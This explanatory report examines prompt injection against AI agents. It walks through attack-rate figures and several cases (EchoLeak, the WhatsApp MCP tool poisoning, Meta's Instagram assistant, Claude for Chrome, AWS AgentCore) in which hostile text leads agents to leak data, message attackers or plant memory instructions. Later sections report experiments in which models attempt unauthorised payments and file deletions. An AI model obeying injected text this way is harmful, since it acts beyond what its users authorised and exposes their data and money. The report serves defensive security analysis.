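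The most detailed figures concern repeated attempts. VentureBeat reported from an Anthropic card of February 2026 that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without outside safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. *When Guardrails Fail* (Vachhani, 2026) identifies the model as Claude Opus 4.6 and the setting as computer use, in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. In a restricted coding environment, the same model's rate was 0% after 200 attempts, so a single figure for the model would hide the difference between settings.

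In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was about as resistant as Claude Opus 4.8 to attacks on agents, and that it had the best result so far on an external injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Those findings extend to Fable 5 because, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the two are the same underlying model, with looser safeguards on Mythos, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. For coding, Digital Applied (2026) gives an attack success rate of 0.41% from the June card, down from 2.09% for Opus 4.8, for an adaptive attacker with 200 attempts per scenario. Digital Applied does not state in its summary whether outside safeguards were on.

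OpenAI tests direct attacks, which come from the user, separately from indirect attacks, which are hidden in content. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card reported that about 0.05% of direct attacks succeeded against the Sol version. The attacks came from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find them. Indirect attacks, which are the danger for an agent that reads email, succeeded on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. These rates are per attempt, whereas the 78.6% for Opus 4.6 counts any success within 200 tries. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

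Chen and colleagues mention further progress that companies reported in October with Gemini 4 and GPT-6.1, but don't think anyone has solved the problem.

### Is half a percent low enough?

If each malicious email has a 0.5% chance of making the invoice agent change a bank account, and the attempts are independent, the chance that 200 emails all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 0.37. The sender therefore has about a 63% chance of at least one success, which may be all the sender needs.

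This is only a rough guide, because real attempts aren't independent. All 200 emails reach the same model with the same tools, and if one wording fails, a slight variation will probably fail too. Some agents are also much easier to attack than others. If the 0.5% came from attacks that always worked on one agent in 200 and never on the rest, then sending 200 emails to an agent picked at random would still have only a 0.5% chance of success.

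The figures for Opus 4.6 show this effect. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, an attacker would be almost certain to succeed within 200 attempts, but the actual success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%.

Repeated attempts can be more dangerous than the calculation implies, because an attacker who learns from failures will improve, as the adaptive searches did. The 200th email may have a much better chance than the first. But a company that notices a run of strange invoices can block the sender long before then.

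Attacks on different companies aren't independent. If a thousand companies run the same agent on the same model, an email that works on one will probably work on many of the others. A 0.5% success rate could then mean that a few companies are compromised each month, or that hardly any are until somebody finds the right wording and sends it to all of them.

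## What has gone wrong in deployed agents?

An attack success rate measures how a model handles hostile text. A deployed agent also has login checks, approval screens and ordinary code around the model, and a mistake in any of these can let an attacker in. Criminals exploited one of the six flaws described here, in which Meta's support assistant gave strangers control of Instagram accounts. Researchers demonstrated the other five.

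### An email in Copilot's search results

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their own emails and documents. It searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's context window, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Those passages can come from emails sent from outside the company.

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw they called EchoLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a simple email could make Copilot send out any data in its context. The attack was "zero-click", meaning the employee didn't have to open or click anything.

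*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes EchoLeak as an extended variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. The attacker's instructions reach the model, which looks up private data and writes it into a link to the attacker's server. In the usual version, the data is sent when the user clicks the link.

Copilot was using the employee's authority to follow instructions from whoever wrote the email. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* notes that Copilot follows strict permission rules. These rules worked, because the employee was allowed to read the documents, but they had no effect once the documents and the email were both in the context window. Aim Labs objected that an "underprivileged email" should not be able to relate to privileged data.

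Microsoft finished its fix in May 2025, before Aim Labs published the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft runs the service, so customers didn't have to install anything. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild.

The public record of the flaw, reproduced in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity 9.3 out of 10 and classifies it as command injection. That category fits poorly, for the same reasons that prompt injection differs from SQL injection. Microsoft could close this route out of the system, but Willison blames a combination that many other products share: access to private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out.

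### A WhatsApp tool and a fact of the day

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets any developer offer tools from a program called an MCP server. Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (7 April 2025) showed how one such server could misuse another.

In one scenario, a user's agent, such as the coding tool Cursor or the Claude Desktop app, is connected to two servers. One is trustworthy and lets the agent read and send WhatsApp messages. An attacker controls the other, which offers a tool that returns a random fact of the day. The user reads the tool's harmless description and approves it. The next time the server starts, it supplies a different description that includes instructions for sending WhatsApp messages. The agent's next WhatsApp message then goes to the attacker's number and includes whatever chat history is in the context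 window.

The attack works even if the agent never calls the attacker's tool, because the model still reads the tool's description. Invariant Labs points out that isolating the server's code would therefore not help. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the agent sent the message from the user's own account.

Two human approvals were supposed to prevent this. The user gave the first before the description changed, and some programs that connect to MCP servers did not notify users of changes. Cursor and Claude Desktop both asked for the second when the agent was about to send the message. But the confirmation box showed an unfamiliar phone number and only the harmless beginning of the message. A careful user might have noticed the number, though most people know their contacts by name.

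This attack requires the user to install a hostile server. Two days later the researchers added an experiment that did not need one. The attacker needs only the user's phone number and sends an ordinary WhatsApp message. When the agent lists recent chats, the tool result includes that message. In a test with Cursor, the agent leaked the user's contacts.

The second attack was somewhat harder, and the text from the first did not work until the researchers adapted it. They suggest that models may give tool results less weight than tool descriptions because of training like OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, or, more simply, that tool results are less prominent in the context window. The first explanation is plausible, but they used only one set-up and reported no success rates.

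Nobody outside the experiment lost anything. Invariant Labs, which sells security software for agents, offered a scanner for MCP servers and urged users to be careful about connecting to untrusted ones. That is good advice against the first attack but not the second, where the only server involved is one the user was right to trust.

### Meta's support assistant

Meta used an AI assistant to help people locked out of their Instagram accounts. On 31 May 2026, instructions for misusing it began to spread on Telegram. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker asks the assistant to link someone else's account to a new email address. The assistant sends a one-time code to that address, and the attacker uses the code to reset the password.

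The authority here was Meta's power to change an account's login details. The attacker was the assistant's user and gave the instruction openly in the chat. The attacker passed the one-time code check, but this proved only that they could read mail at the new address. The system did not check whether that address belonged to the account's owner.

The Instagram attack, in which the attacker named an account, is very similar to what happened at Tymshare, where a customer named a file he had no right to change and the compiler changed it for him.

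Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people as affected, 30 of them in Maine. It dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, the day the instructions spread publicly, so attackers may have had 44 days before Meta noticed.

The figure of 20,225 is an upper bound, although This Week in Security reported it as a minimum. According to SecurityWeek, Meta counted people whose passwords had been reset through the support tool, who had no two-factor login, and whose accounts the hackers had probably entered. Meta's lawyer noted that the rightful owners may have been responsible for some of that activity, so the true number could be smaller.

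Attackers who took over an account could see its owner's contact details, date of birth and direct messages. They defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images. They also claimed to have taken short account names, whose resale value they estimated at more than half a million dollars. The attackers said the method failed on accounts with two-factor login turned on, which fits the way Meta counted.

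The evidence suggests that a bug, rather than a fooled assistant, caused the breach. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at the telecoms company Lumen, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff. But Meta's letter to the attorney general, quoted in *Meta Discloses Instagram Data Breach As Cyberthieves Access up to 20,225 Accounts* (Devitt, 2026), blames a bug and says that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended". A company might well prefer that explanation, but the video shows a plain request rather than an elaborate deception, and The Decoder describes the fault as a recovery tool that sent reset links to unverified addresses.

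A more cautious model might have refused some of these requests, but it would still have had to decide from a conversation whether a stranger owned an account. Ordinary code could instead have compared the new address with the one on file. With that check, owners who had lost access to their old address would have needed other proof of identity, which takes longer, and Meta probably hoped to avoid that kind of delay.

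Meta disabled the chatbot, cancelled the manipulated links and made affected users reset their passwords.

### A forged click in Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension from Anthropic that lets its Claude models operate websites where the user is already logged in. In July 2026, the firm Manifold Security reported that another extension could start some of Claude's tasks by pretending to be the user. The Hacker News (2026) examined the extension's code and confirmed the finding.

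In April another firm, LayerX, had already found a related flaw, known as ClaudeBleed. Claude for Chrome accepted requests from Anthropic's website, claude.ai, without checking which script on the page had sent them, so a rogue extension could insert its own script and give Claude any instruction. LayerX called this a confused-deputy problem. According to CyberScoop, LayerX reported the flaw on 27 April and considered the fix that Anthropic issued on 6 May only partial.

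After that fix, the page could request only nine tasks built into the extension. Three are practice exercises, three work with particular commercial sites, and the other three read the user's Gmail, calendar, and latest Google document with its comments. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) notes that the fix did not limit who could request these tasks.

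A task starts when the user clicks a button on the page. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but Claude for Chrome did not check this. A rogue extension could therefore forge the click, and Claude would begin reading the mail with the user's authority. The check against the list of tasks did not prevent this, because reading Gmail is on the list.

By default, the user must then click an approval box before the task starts, which helps only if they notice that they never asked for the task. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 for users who had switched on "Act without asking", where the task starts without a prompt. A second flaw could make Claude's panel open with its permission checks off, although nothing outside the extension could trigger it at the time.

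A rogue extension can hijack Claude this way only if it already has permission to run scripts on claude.ai, so the claim in Constantin's *AI agent security* (2026) that any browser extension could do so is too broad. An extension with that permission is a threat even without Claude, but through Claude it can also reach the user's email, when the user agreed only to let it alter one website. Close described the same mistake in cross-site request forgery.

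Manifold reported both flaws on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said it was already tracking the cause of the forged click under ClaudeBleed, which "remains open pending a complete fix". It also said that only the extension itself turns off the permission checks, and that it does so for tasks the user has told it to run unattended. In early July, eight releases later, Manifold found the relevant code unchanged, and there was still no patch on 14 July. The Hacker News mentions no victims.

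Manifold got the same result with three Claude models. This is to be expected, because the model receives a genuine Anthropic prompt from genuine Anthropic software and has no sign that anything is wrong.

### Credentials on an AWS agent service

Customers run agents on Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service from Amazon's cloud company, AWS. Its Code Interpreter runs programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain any damage. The customer can attach an execution role to Code Interpreter, a set of AWS permissions that comes with temporary credentials.

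Programs often need extra packages of published code, so AWS supplied a helper that takes a package's name and builds the command to install it. Sergio Garcia of the security firm BeyondTrust found that a specially written name could add another command. "We just needed a package name the validation would accept," Garcia says in *A Package Name Was All It Took* (Smith, 2026). The added command ran inside the sandbox and could read the role's credentials.

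The sandbox had the customer's authority through the role. The hostile name could come from a user, a package list in an untrusted code repository, or other content the agent had processed. The name passed the helper's filter, and AWS would then accept the credentials as valid. BeyondTrust warned that the attacker's activity could look like normal use in AWS's logs.

*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) lists three conditions for the credentials to leak: the attacker could influence the package name, the customer had a vulnerable version of the software, and the customer had attached a role. If the role was narrow, there was little to steal. The sandbox kept code from getting out, as designed, but the credentials were already inside it.

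AWS needed two attempts to fix the helper. The original filter rejected a short list of dangerous characters and missed one. In April 2026 AWS replaced it with a rule for what a package name should look like, and Garcia found a way past that too. The version released in July marks each name as plain text, so the software that runs the command no longer interprets anything in it. This works for the same reason a parameterised query does, since the installer only needs to look the name up.

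For customers who couldn't upgrade, AWS's *CVE-2026-12530* (2026) suggests addressing the first flaw by restricting the helper to a fixed list of approved packages written into the application's code. For the second, AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026) tells them not to give the helper "untrusted or model-generated input". This advice is sound, but it is striking for a helper used to build agents, because agents normally pass a model's output to their tools. Following it means that the programmer, rather than the model, chooses the helper's input.

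Ten days after BeyondTrust published its findings, Zenity Labs described a different problem with the same service. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *AgentCorruption* that Zenity's researchers built a simple agent that could make web requests, and that it fetched its own temporary credentials and sent them to the researchers' server when asked to in an ordinary chat.

Those credentials allowed far more than the agent's job required. The default role that AWS attached to agents covered every AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region. With it, the researchers could download other agents' code, read private conversations and retrieve stored keys for outside services. They also planted entries in other agents' long-term memory, instructing those agents to take directions from an outside web page before each answer. A planted entry can stay in memory until somebody finds it, even though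 stolen credentials expire within hours.

Zenity reported the access to credentials on 25 December 2025 and the overly broad role on 12 January 2026. In February AWS made the credentials harder to fetch. Zenity found the role unchanged on 22 June. On 29 September it found that the role was much narrower and no longer allowed an agent to call other agents or read private conversations. AWS denies that this was a vulnerability and calls what Zenity found "expected and documented behavior".

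AWS's default was poor, whatever the documentation says, because it let anyone who could chat with one public agent reach all the others. AWS eventually changed it, though it has a point that customers could always have written a narrower role for each agent.

### Which failures needed the model to be confused?

A model that always knew whose words it was reading would have prevented some of these failures and made no difference to others.

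| Case | Criminals or researchers? | Did the model have to confuse its sources? | Ordinary safeguard that was missing or too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Researchers | Yes, it followed an email | A block on sending private data to outside addresses |
| WhatsApp | Researchers | Yes, it followed a tool description or a message | A new approval when a description changes, and a full view of each outgoing message |
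| Meta's assistant | Criminals | No | A check that the email address belonged to the account's owner |
| Claude for Chrome | Researchers | No | A check that a person had made the click |
| AWS package helper | Researchers | No | Treating the package name as plain text |
| AWS default role | Researchers | No | A role limited to one agent |

Training a model to resist injected instructions should help in the first two cases. It would do little in the Meta case or in Zenity's chat with its agent, because the attacker in both was the user, and such training teaches the model to trust the user. A company that opens an agent to the public has to assume that some users are hostile, and correctly tagging their messages as user messages doesn't change what they are entitled to.

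The package helper is a mixed case. If a user typed the hostile name, the model only passed it on. If the name came from a repository, the agent may have been doing its job properly, since installing a project's listed packages is a normal step in running the project.

Of the last four cases, Claude for Chrome comes closest to being an ordinary bug in an AI product, because the fault lies in a few lines of conventional code. But the bug matters because the extension can act across all of the user's accounts, while a forged click on most web pages would achieve much less.

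At AWS, the agent also changed who could reach the bug. In a conventional program, a developer usually chooses the packages in advance, so a weak filter on package names might never be given a malicious name. An agent chooses packages as it works, based on text that strangers may have written. Meta's assistant similarly gave anyone who opened a chat access to a powerful account-recovery tool, although a web form with the same missing check would have been just as easy to abuse.

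Programmers can fix missing checks completely, which they can't do with confused models, though not always at the first attempt. AWS's second filter and Anthropic's list of nine tasks both restricted what an attacker could send but left the underlying mistake in place. AWS later corrected its mistake by changing how the command treats the name.

These six cases can't show which kind of failure is more common, because researchers look where they expect to find flaws, and a flaw in a famous product is more likely to make the news.

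### How common are real attacks?

Published flaws are a poor guide to what attackers do. Constantin counts four research results against AI agents in about ten days of July 2026, but that count mostly reflects how many researchers were working on the subject.

SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a July report by Check Point, which sells security products. Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection among its customers rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of all the prompts it observed.

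A detection is only a piece of text that a program has flagged, so a detection rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of prompts contain an attack. If they did, a busy company's agents would meet many attacks every day. Suppose instead that 0.2% of prompts contain an attack, and that a detector catches all of them but also flags 0.8% of the harmless ones. It would flag about 1% of all prompts, and four out of five detections would be false alarms. These rates are invented, but they show how much the detection rate depends on the detector when attacks are rare.

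The fivefold rise is also hard to interpret. Attackers may have become more active as more companies give agents access to mail and money. Check Point might also have improved its detector or gained customers who use more agents, and some of the flagged text could come from companies testing their own defences. A count of detections also doesn't measure how many agents obeyed or what their owners lost.

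Counts can also be too low. A detector misses attacks that look like normal business, such as a polite notice of new bank details. BeyondTrust's warning about AWS's logs applies to anyone searching for intruders afterwards. A filter for injected instructions would probably have found nothing at Meta, where the attackers needed no hidden text.

The Instagram figure is more informative because Meta counted accounts rather than suspicious messages and explained who was included. It became public through a notice to a state regulator about stolen personal data. A company whose agent pays the wrong supplier may not have to file such a notice, and could easily record the loss as ordinary invoice fraud.

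## Why do valid credentials and permission checks not stop it?

Suppose the invoice agent acts on a forged notice of new bank details and pays a supplier's invoice into a thief's account. The payment system checks this request, as it does every request, and accepts it.

### One payment, four checks

The agent's access probably comes through OAuth, a widely used standard that lets people give software limited access to an account without handing over a password. The owner logs in to an authorisation server and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The server then issues an access token, which the software around the model attaches to each request. According to *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), such a token often contains the identities of the agent and the user it acts for,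 the system that should accept the token, and the scopes.

When the request to pay the thief arrives, the checks go like this:

| Check | What the payment system tests | Why the thief's payment passes |
|---|---|---|
| Login | Whether the caller is the company's invoice agent | It is |
| Token | Whether the token is genuine, current and meant for this system | The owner approved it last week |
| Scope | Whether the token permits queueing payments | The agent needs that permission for honest invoices too |
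| Argument format | Whether the account number and amount are well formed | The thief has a real bank account |

The results of the credential and permission checks don't depend on why the agent made the request. Whatever the reason, the token names the owner as the person the agent acts for.

In SC Media's *After the identity fix*, the engineer Nik Kale describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise a PDF, and hidden instructions in the file lead the agent to change a customer's email address and trigger a password reset. This happens even though every credential is narrow and short-lived. Kale argues that identity controls establish who is making a request, but not whether anybody asked for it.

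### Would a more specific token help?

Scopes are coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out that permission to send email doesn't specify the task, the recipient or what the message may contain. OAuth's Rich Authorization Requests extension allows more detail, so the invoice agent's software could ask for permission to pay up to £2,000 into a specific account.

Asking the owner to approve a detailed payment request would help if ordinary code took the account number from a record that the agent couldn't change. If the model fills in the number after reading a forged notice, the request shows the thief's account number, and the owner has to notice that it is wrong.

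Kasselman and colleagues also recommend transaction tokens, which carry the details of a single transaction. A payment system may pass a request through several small services, and a thief who finds an ordinary access token in one of their logs could use it to start a different payment. A transaction token prevents this because it works only with the details it was issued for. But if the account number was already wrong when the token was issued, the token protects the wrong payment from tampering.

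### What agent frameworks check

The designers of a payment system could reasonably leave the decision to the company's own software, since the company knows its suppliers. Developers often build that software on a framework, a code library that runs the agent's loop and connects the model to its tools.

Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. The audit looked for per-call authorisation, which is a check outside the model that a specific call, with its argument values, is allowed at that moment. The check had to be on by default and refuse the call if anything went wrong. None of the three had a check that met these requirements.

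LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit all control which tools are exposed to the model. The paper calls this "capability gating", which has little to do with capabilities in Hardy's sense. LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by the name the model writes, usually check that the arguments have the right form, and run it. A developer can add a human approval step. LlamaIndex works similarly, and if the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the framework reports this to the model rather than raising a security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer restrict the available actions and the key's permissions, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, currency and customer the model supplies.

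In a demonstration, Mellafe Zuvic fed LangChain a prepared model output containing an instruction to replace a merchant's payout account with an attacker's. With default settings, LangChain made the change in a simulated payment system.

It would be unfair to call this a bug, and Mellafe Zuvic doesn't report it as one. A general framework can't determine which accounts a company wants to pay, and a developer can put a check inside the payment tool. Stripe's servers, which the audit didn't cover, may make further checks. The danger is that a developer who has carefully chosen the agent's tools may think permissions are settled.

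Other frameworks have the same gap. In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran LangGraph, inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in authorisation in any of the three. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells access controls for agents, but their result for LangGraph agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's. *Authorization Architectures* describes a related gap in Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud permission systems, which can restrict the kinds of tool an agent calls but don't record which user's task justifies a particular call.

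### How often do models attempt such calls?

A missing check does little harm if models rarely make unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic compared 27 models in a sandbox, using injected text that presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. An attack counted as successful if the model attempted the unauthorised call or gave equivalent evidence of obeying the injected text, such as revealing a planted string. No real money or data left the sandbox, so the success rates measure attempts rather than actual breaches.

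On average, 12 cheaper models made the attempt 60.3% of the time, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagships. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air, both in the cheaper group, made it every time. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 made it 8.7% of the time and a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, but some others had high rates.

Mellafe Zuvic infers that the group of cheaper models matters most in practice, because companies tend to use cheap models for high-volume work. That is plausible for a job like paying invoices, but the study has no data on which models companies use. It also gives no confidence interval for the difference between the groups, and several of the models are now old.

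A separate experiment measured how much the wording mattered. It compared a crude demand with text that presented the same action as part of the user's task:

| Model | Attempts after a crude demand | Attempts after task-related wording |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57.1% |
| Mistral Large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24.0% | 4.0% |

Latam-GPT, a Latin American model built on Llama 3.1, showed a drop in Spanish instead. Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed version that wrote its tool calls as plain text, so the drop may reflect formatting trouble rather than resistance. For the other three models, a test with crude demands would have badly underestimated the risk from a message such as a polite notice of new bank details. One author wrote all of the test cases, and each was a single turn.

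### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, ordinary code that sits between the model and the tools. It receives each proposed call and applies these rules in order:

1. Scope: the tool must appear in the operator's policy.
2. Authorisation: each restricted argument must have a value on the operator's list for it. For the invoice agent, the account must belong to an approved supplier.
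3. Money ceiling: the amount must be a finite number between zero and a set limit.
4. Idempotency: where repeating a call would do harm, trusted software must supply a key that identifies this one operation, so that a payment system can recognise a repeat. ScopeGate checks only that the key is present.
5. Default deny: a call goes ahead only if it passes every stage, and any error counts as a refusal.

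The authorisation stage would stop the payment to the thief. A forged notice can change the account number the model writes, but not the operator's list, which is outside the context window.

Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. This is hard for the invoice agent to meet because one of its twelve tools updates supplier records. If ScopeGate took its approved accounts from those records, the agent could save the thief's account there and then pay it. The company would have to remove the update tool or have a clerk keep a separate list. Legitimate changes of bank account would then have to wait for the clerk too.

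ScopeGate stopped all 48 prepared attempts to get past it, which included look-alike characters, altered tool names, arguments of the wrong type and strange amounts. An earlier version had let through a payment with the amount "NaN", a value that computers use for "not a number", because checking whether NaN is greater than the limit returns "false". The corrected rule requires a finite amount within the permitted range, which excludes NaN.

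In another test, GLM-5.2 acted as the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. All 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed, and the other 11 calls were malformed or harmless. In a simulated payment service, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air each tried to pay an attacker in all ten trials, and ScopeGate blocked them.

These results are encouraging but unsurprising, since an exact comparison with a short list should be hard to fool. There is less evidence that ScopeGate lets legitimate work through. It allowed all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but a system that wrongly refused 26% of such calls would still have about a 5% chance of allowing all ten (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

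The rules also allow some unwanted payments. They check each argument separately, so an attacker might get the agent to pay an approved supplier for goods that never arrived. They keep no running total, so several payments below the limit could add up to a large loss. ScopeGate can establish that an account is acceptable, but not that the owner wanted the payment. It also has no effect on tools that bypass it or on what the agent writes in its answers, and Mellafe Zuvic describes it as containment rather than a cure for prompt injection.

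### When a trusted system signs an attacker's text

A company could also try to authenticate the text that the agent reads. Suppose a mail service saves suppliers' emails to the agent's memory. For each email, it computes a short code from the text and a secret key, and stores the code as a signature. Before the agent reads the email, other software computes the code again and discards the email if the codes differ. Someone without the key can't forge a saved email or alter one unnoticed.

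But the mail service signs every message it receives. The forged notice gets a valid signature because the service did receive it and nobody has changed it since.

In one experiment in Leong (2026), *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, a properly signed record contained a request for an action that the agent should not have taken. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 attempted the action in all 100 of their trials, and GPT-5-nano attempted it in 62. These figures come from the October version of the study, which Leong heavily corrected after first publishing it in August.

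A check outside the model, which required a separate permission token, stopped every attempt by GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-nano. In the tests of GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano, the check didn't cover the requested action. The action reached the tool in 38% of trials with GPT-4.1-mini and in all trials with GPT-4.1-nano.

Leong then tested signatures and permissions together on real folders in a sandbox, with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the agent's software held a permission token, the token covered deletions in one temporary folder.

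| What the agent's software received | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | The software rejected every record before the model saw it |
| A signed hostile record, with no deletion permission | 150 | The models made 123 attempts and deleted nothing |
| A signed hostile record aimed outside the permitted folder | 108 | The models deleted nothing |
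| A signed hostile record aimed inside the permitted folder | 42 | The models deleted files in 31 trials |

The 750 rejections show that the software worked as designed, but they don't measure how well it would withstand a determined attacker. The software also worked as designed in the 31 trials with deletions, where the requests passed its checks because the signature was genuine and the permission covered the folder. The true number of trials with deletions may be a little higher, because a limit on output length cut off some of Claude's replies. When Leong raised the limit, the count rose to 36 of 42.

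Checking whether a file was inside the permitted folder required following links. In 34 attempts, the model used a link that was inside the folder but pointed outside it. Leong's check followed the link and refused all 34 attempts, which a check of the path's text alone would have allowed.

Signatures can stop outsiders from forging a message from the administrator, but an attacker may not need to impersonate anyone. In a related experiment where the system prompt didn't forbid deletion, all ten models that Leong tested acted on a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority.

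### Handing the job to a second agent

Companies often divide work among agents, and a user's limits can be lost as the work passes from one agent to another. *Authorization Architectures* describes an example that closely matches the invoice agent. This time the owner asks a coordinating agent only to summarise the invoices in the inbox. The company also has a finance agent, which holds a payment credential because its job is to make payments.

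The coordinating agent opens an email in which a thief asks for a payment. It passes the request to the finance agent without mentioning that the owner asked only for a summary. The finance agent calls the payment tool with its own valid credential, and the payment system accepts the call.

| Part of the system | What it receives | Does this include the owner's limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating agent | The owner's request for a summary, and the thief's email | Yes |
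| Finance agent | A message asking it to pay an invoice | No |
| Payment system | A payment request with the finance agent's credential | No |

The message between the two agents leaves out the limit. The owner had expressed it in ordinary language, and neither agent's credentials reflected it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because a coordinating agent normally shortens a task before passing it on, and a helper often gets only the part it seems to need.

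Repeating the limit in the message would help only if the finance agent followed it, since its credential would still permit payments. A firmer solution is to pass authority along with the task. With OAuth's token exchange, the coordinating agent can exchange its token for one for the finance agent, and the new token can record that the authority came from the owner through the coordinating agent. This record makes it easier to investigate afterwards, but the exchange stops the payment only if the new token is read-only and the finance agent can't fall back on its own credential.

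Dantuluri and Sundi simulated a hijacked helper in an environment with 8,100 possible actions. The helper could perform all of them if it had received the full credential, but an average of only 1.5 if it had received a token narrowed to its task. The size of this gap is mostly a result of how they built the simulation, but the simulation does show that with narrowed tokens, the possible damage depends on the task rather than on how many systems the company has.

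Their claim that this blocks confused deputies is too strong. If the owner had asked for the invoices to be paid, a correctly narrowed token would have to permit payments. Unless the token also named the right accounts, it could allow the thief's payment, for the same reason that Leong's models could delete files inside the permitted folder.

### What the standards require

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol. The current version of its *Authorization* rules (July 2026) makes authorisation optional, but a server that runs over the web and supports authorisation should follow OAuth. Each token must be for one particular server, and the agent's software should request only the scopes it needs.

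If a call needs a scope that the agent's token lacks, the server should name the missing scope, and software acting for a user should normally request a new token that adds it to the old ones. The agent's permissions can therefore grow as it works, and a call prompted by a hostile email can trigger that request as easily as a legitimate call can. The user may have to approve the added scope, but people usually do.

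Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids servers to accept tokens meant for other servers or to forward a client's token to another service. Both documents leave developers to check whether the owner wants to pay the account in a payment call. Dantuluri and Sundi add that the protocol has no way to narrow authority each time one agent delegates to another.

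Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* uses the term "confused deputy problem" in a narrower sense. It describes a server that connects many programs to an outside service under a single identity. Once a user has approved that identity, the browser remembers the approval. An attacker can then register a new program and get the user to click a link, and the outside service skips the consent screen and gives the attacker access. The remedy is to ask for consent separately for each program. This is a confused deputy problem, but it doesn't require a model to misread anything, so even a complete fix would not stop an invoice agent from paying thieves.

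The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues covers more of the problem. It says that the model must never have access to credentials, and that clicking an approval box inside the agent's own program is not enough to authorise an action. The authorisation server has to record the approval as a formal grant. However, the draft does not explain how to turn the agent's task, which it calls a "mission", into a list of permissions, and this is the hard part of handling a request like "pay yesterday's invoices".

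An IETF working group has adopted the draft, and by September had replaced Kasselman and colleagues' version with its own. A separate draft, *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (2026), proposes combining several OAuth extensions, including evidence of the user's consent and delegation through several agents. Better evidence of consent would help in a dispute, but proof that the owner agreed to have invoices paid doesn't prove that the owner agreed to pay this account. Both documents began as nonbinding proposals.

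NIST, the US standards agency, has so far concentrated on identity and on protecting tokens. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on how organisations can avoid exposing tokens to attackers, but the thief in the invoice example never needs to see a token. On the agency's blog, *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026) argues that agents need a strong identity foundation, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) covers how to design systems that manage those identities.

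In February, NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, raised broader questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with its task. When announcing the paper, NIST (2026) also invited comments on controls that could prevent or limit prompt injection. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference listing that describes a planned demonstration project. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still invites comments on what the project should cover.

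## What should a threat model assume about the model?

Training has made models much harder to fool, but some attacks still work, so the company has to decide how far to trust the invoice agent's language model when writing its threat model.

### The British assessment

In December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Capabilities would have fixed Tymshare's compiler, but he argues that no comparable fix exists for a language model because it has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

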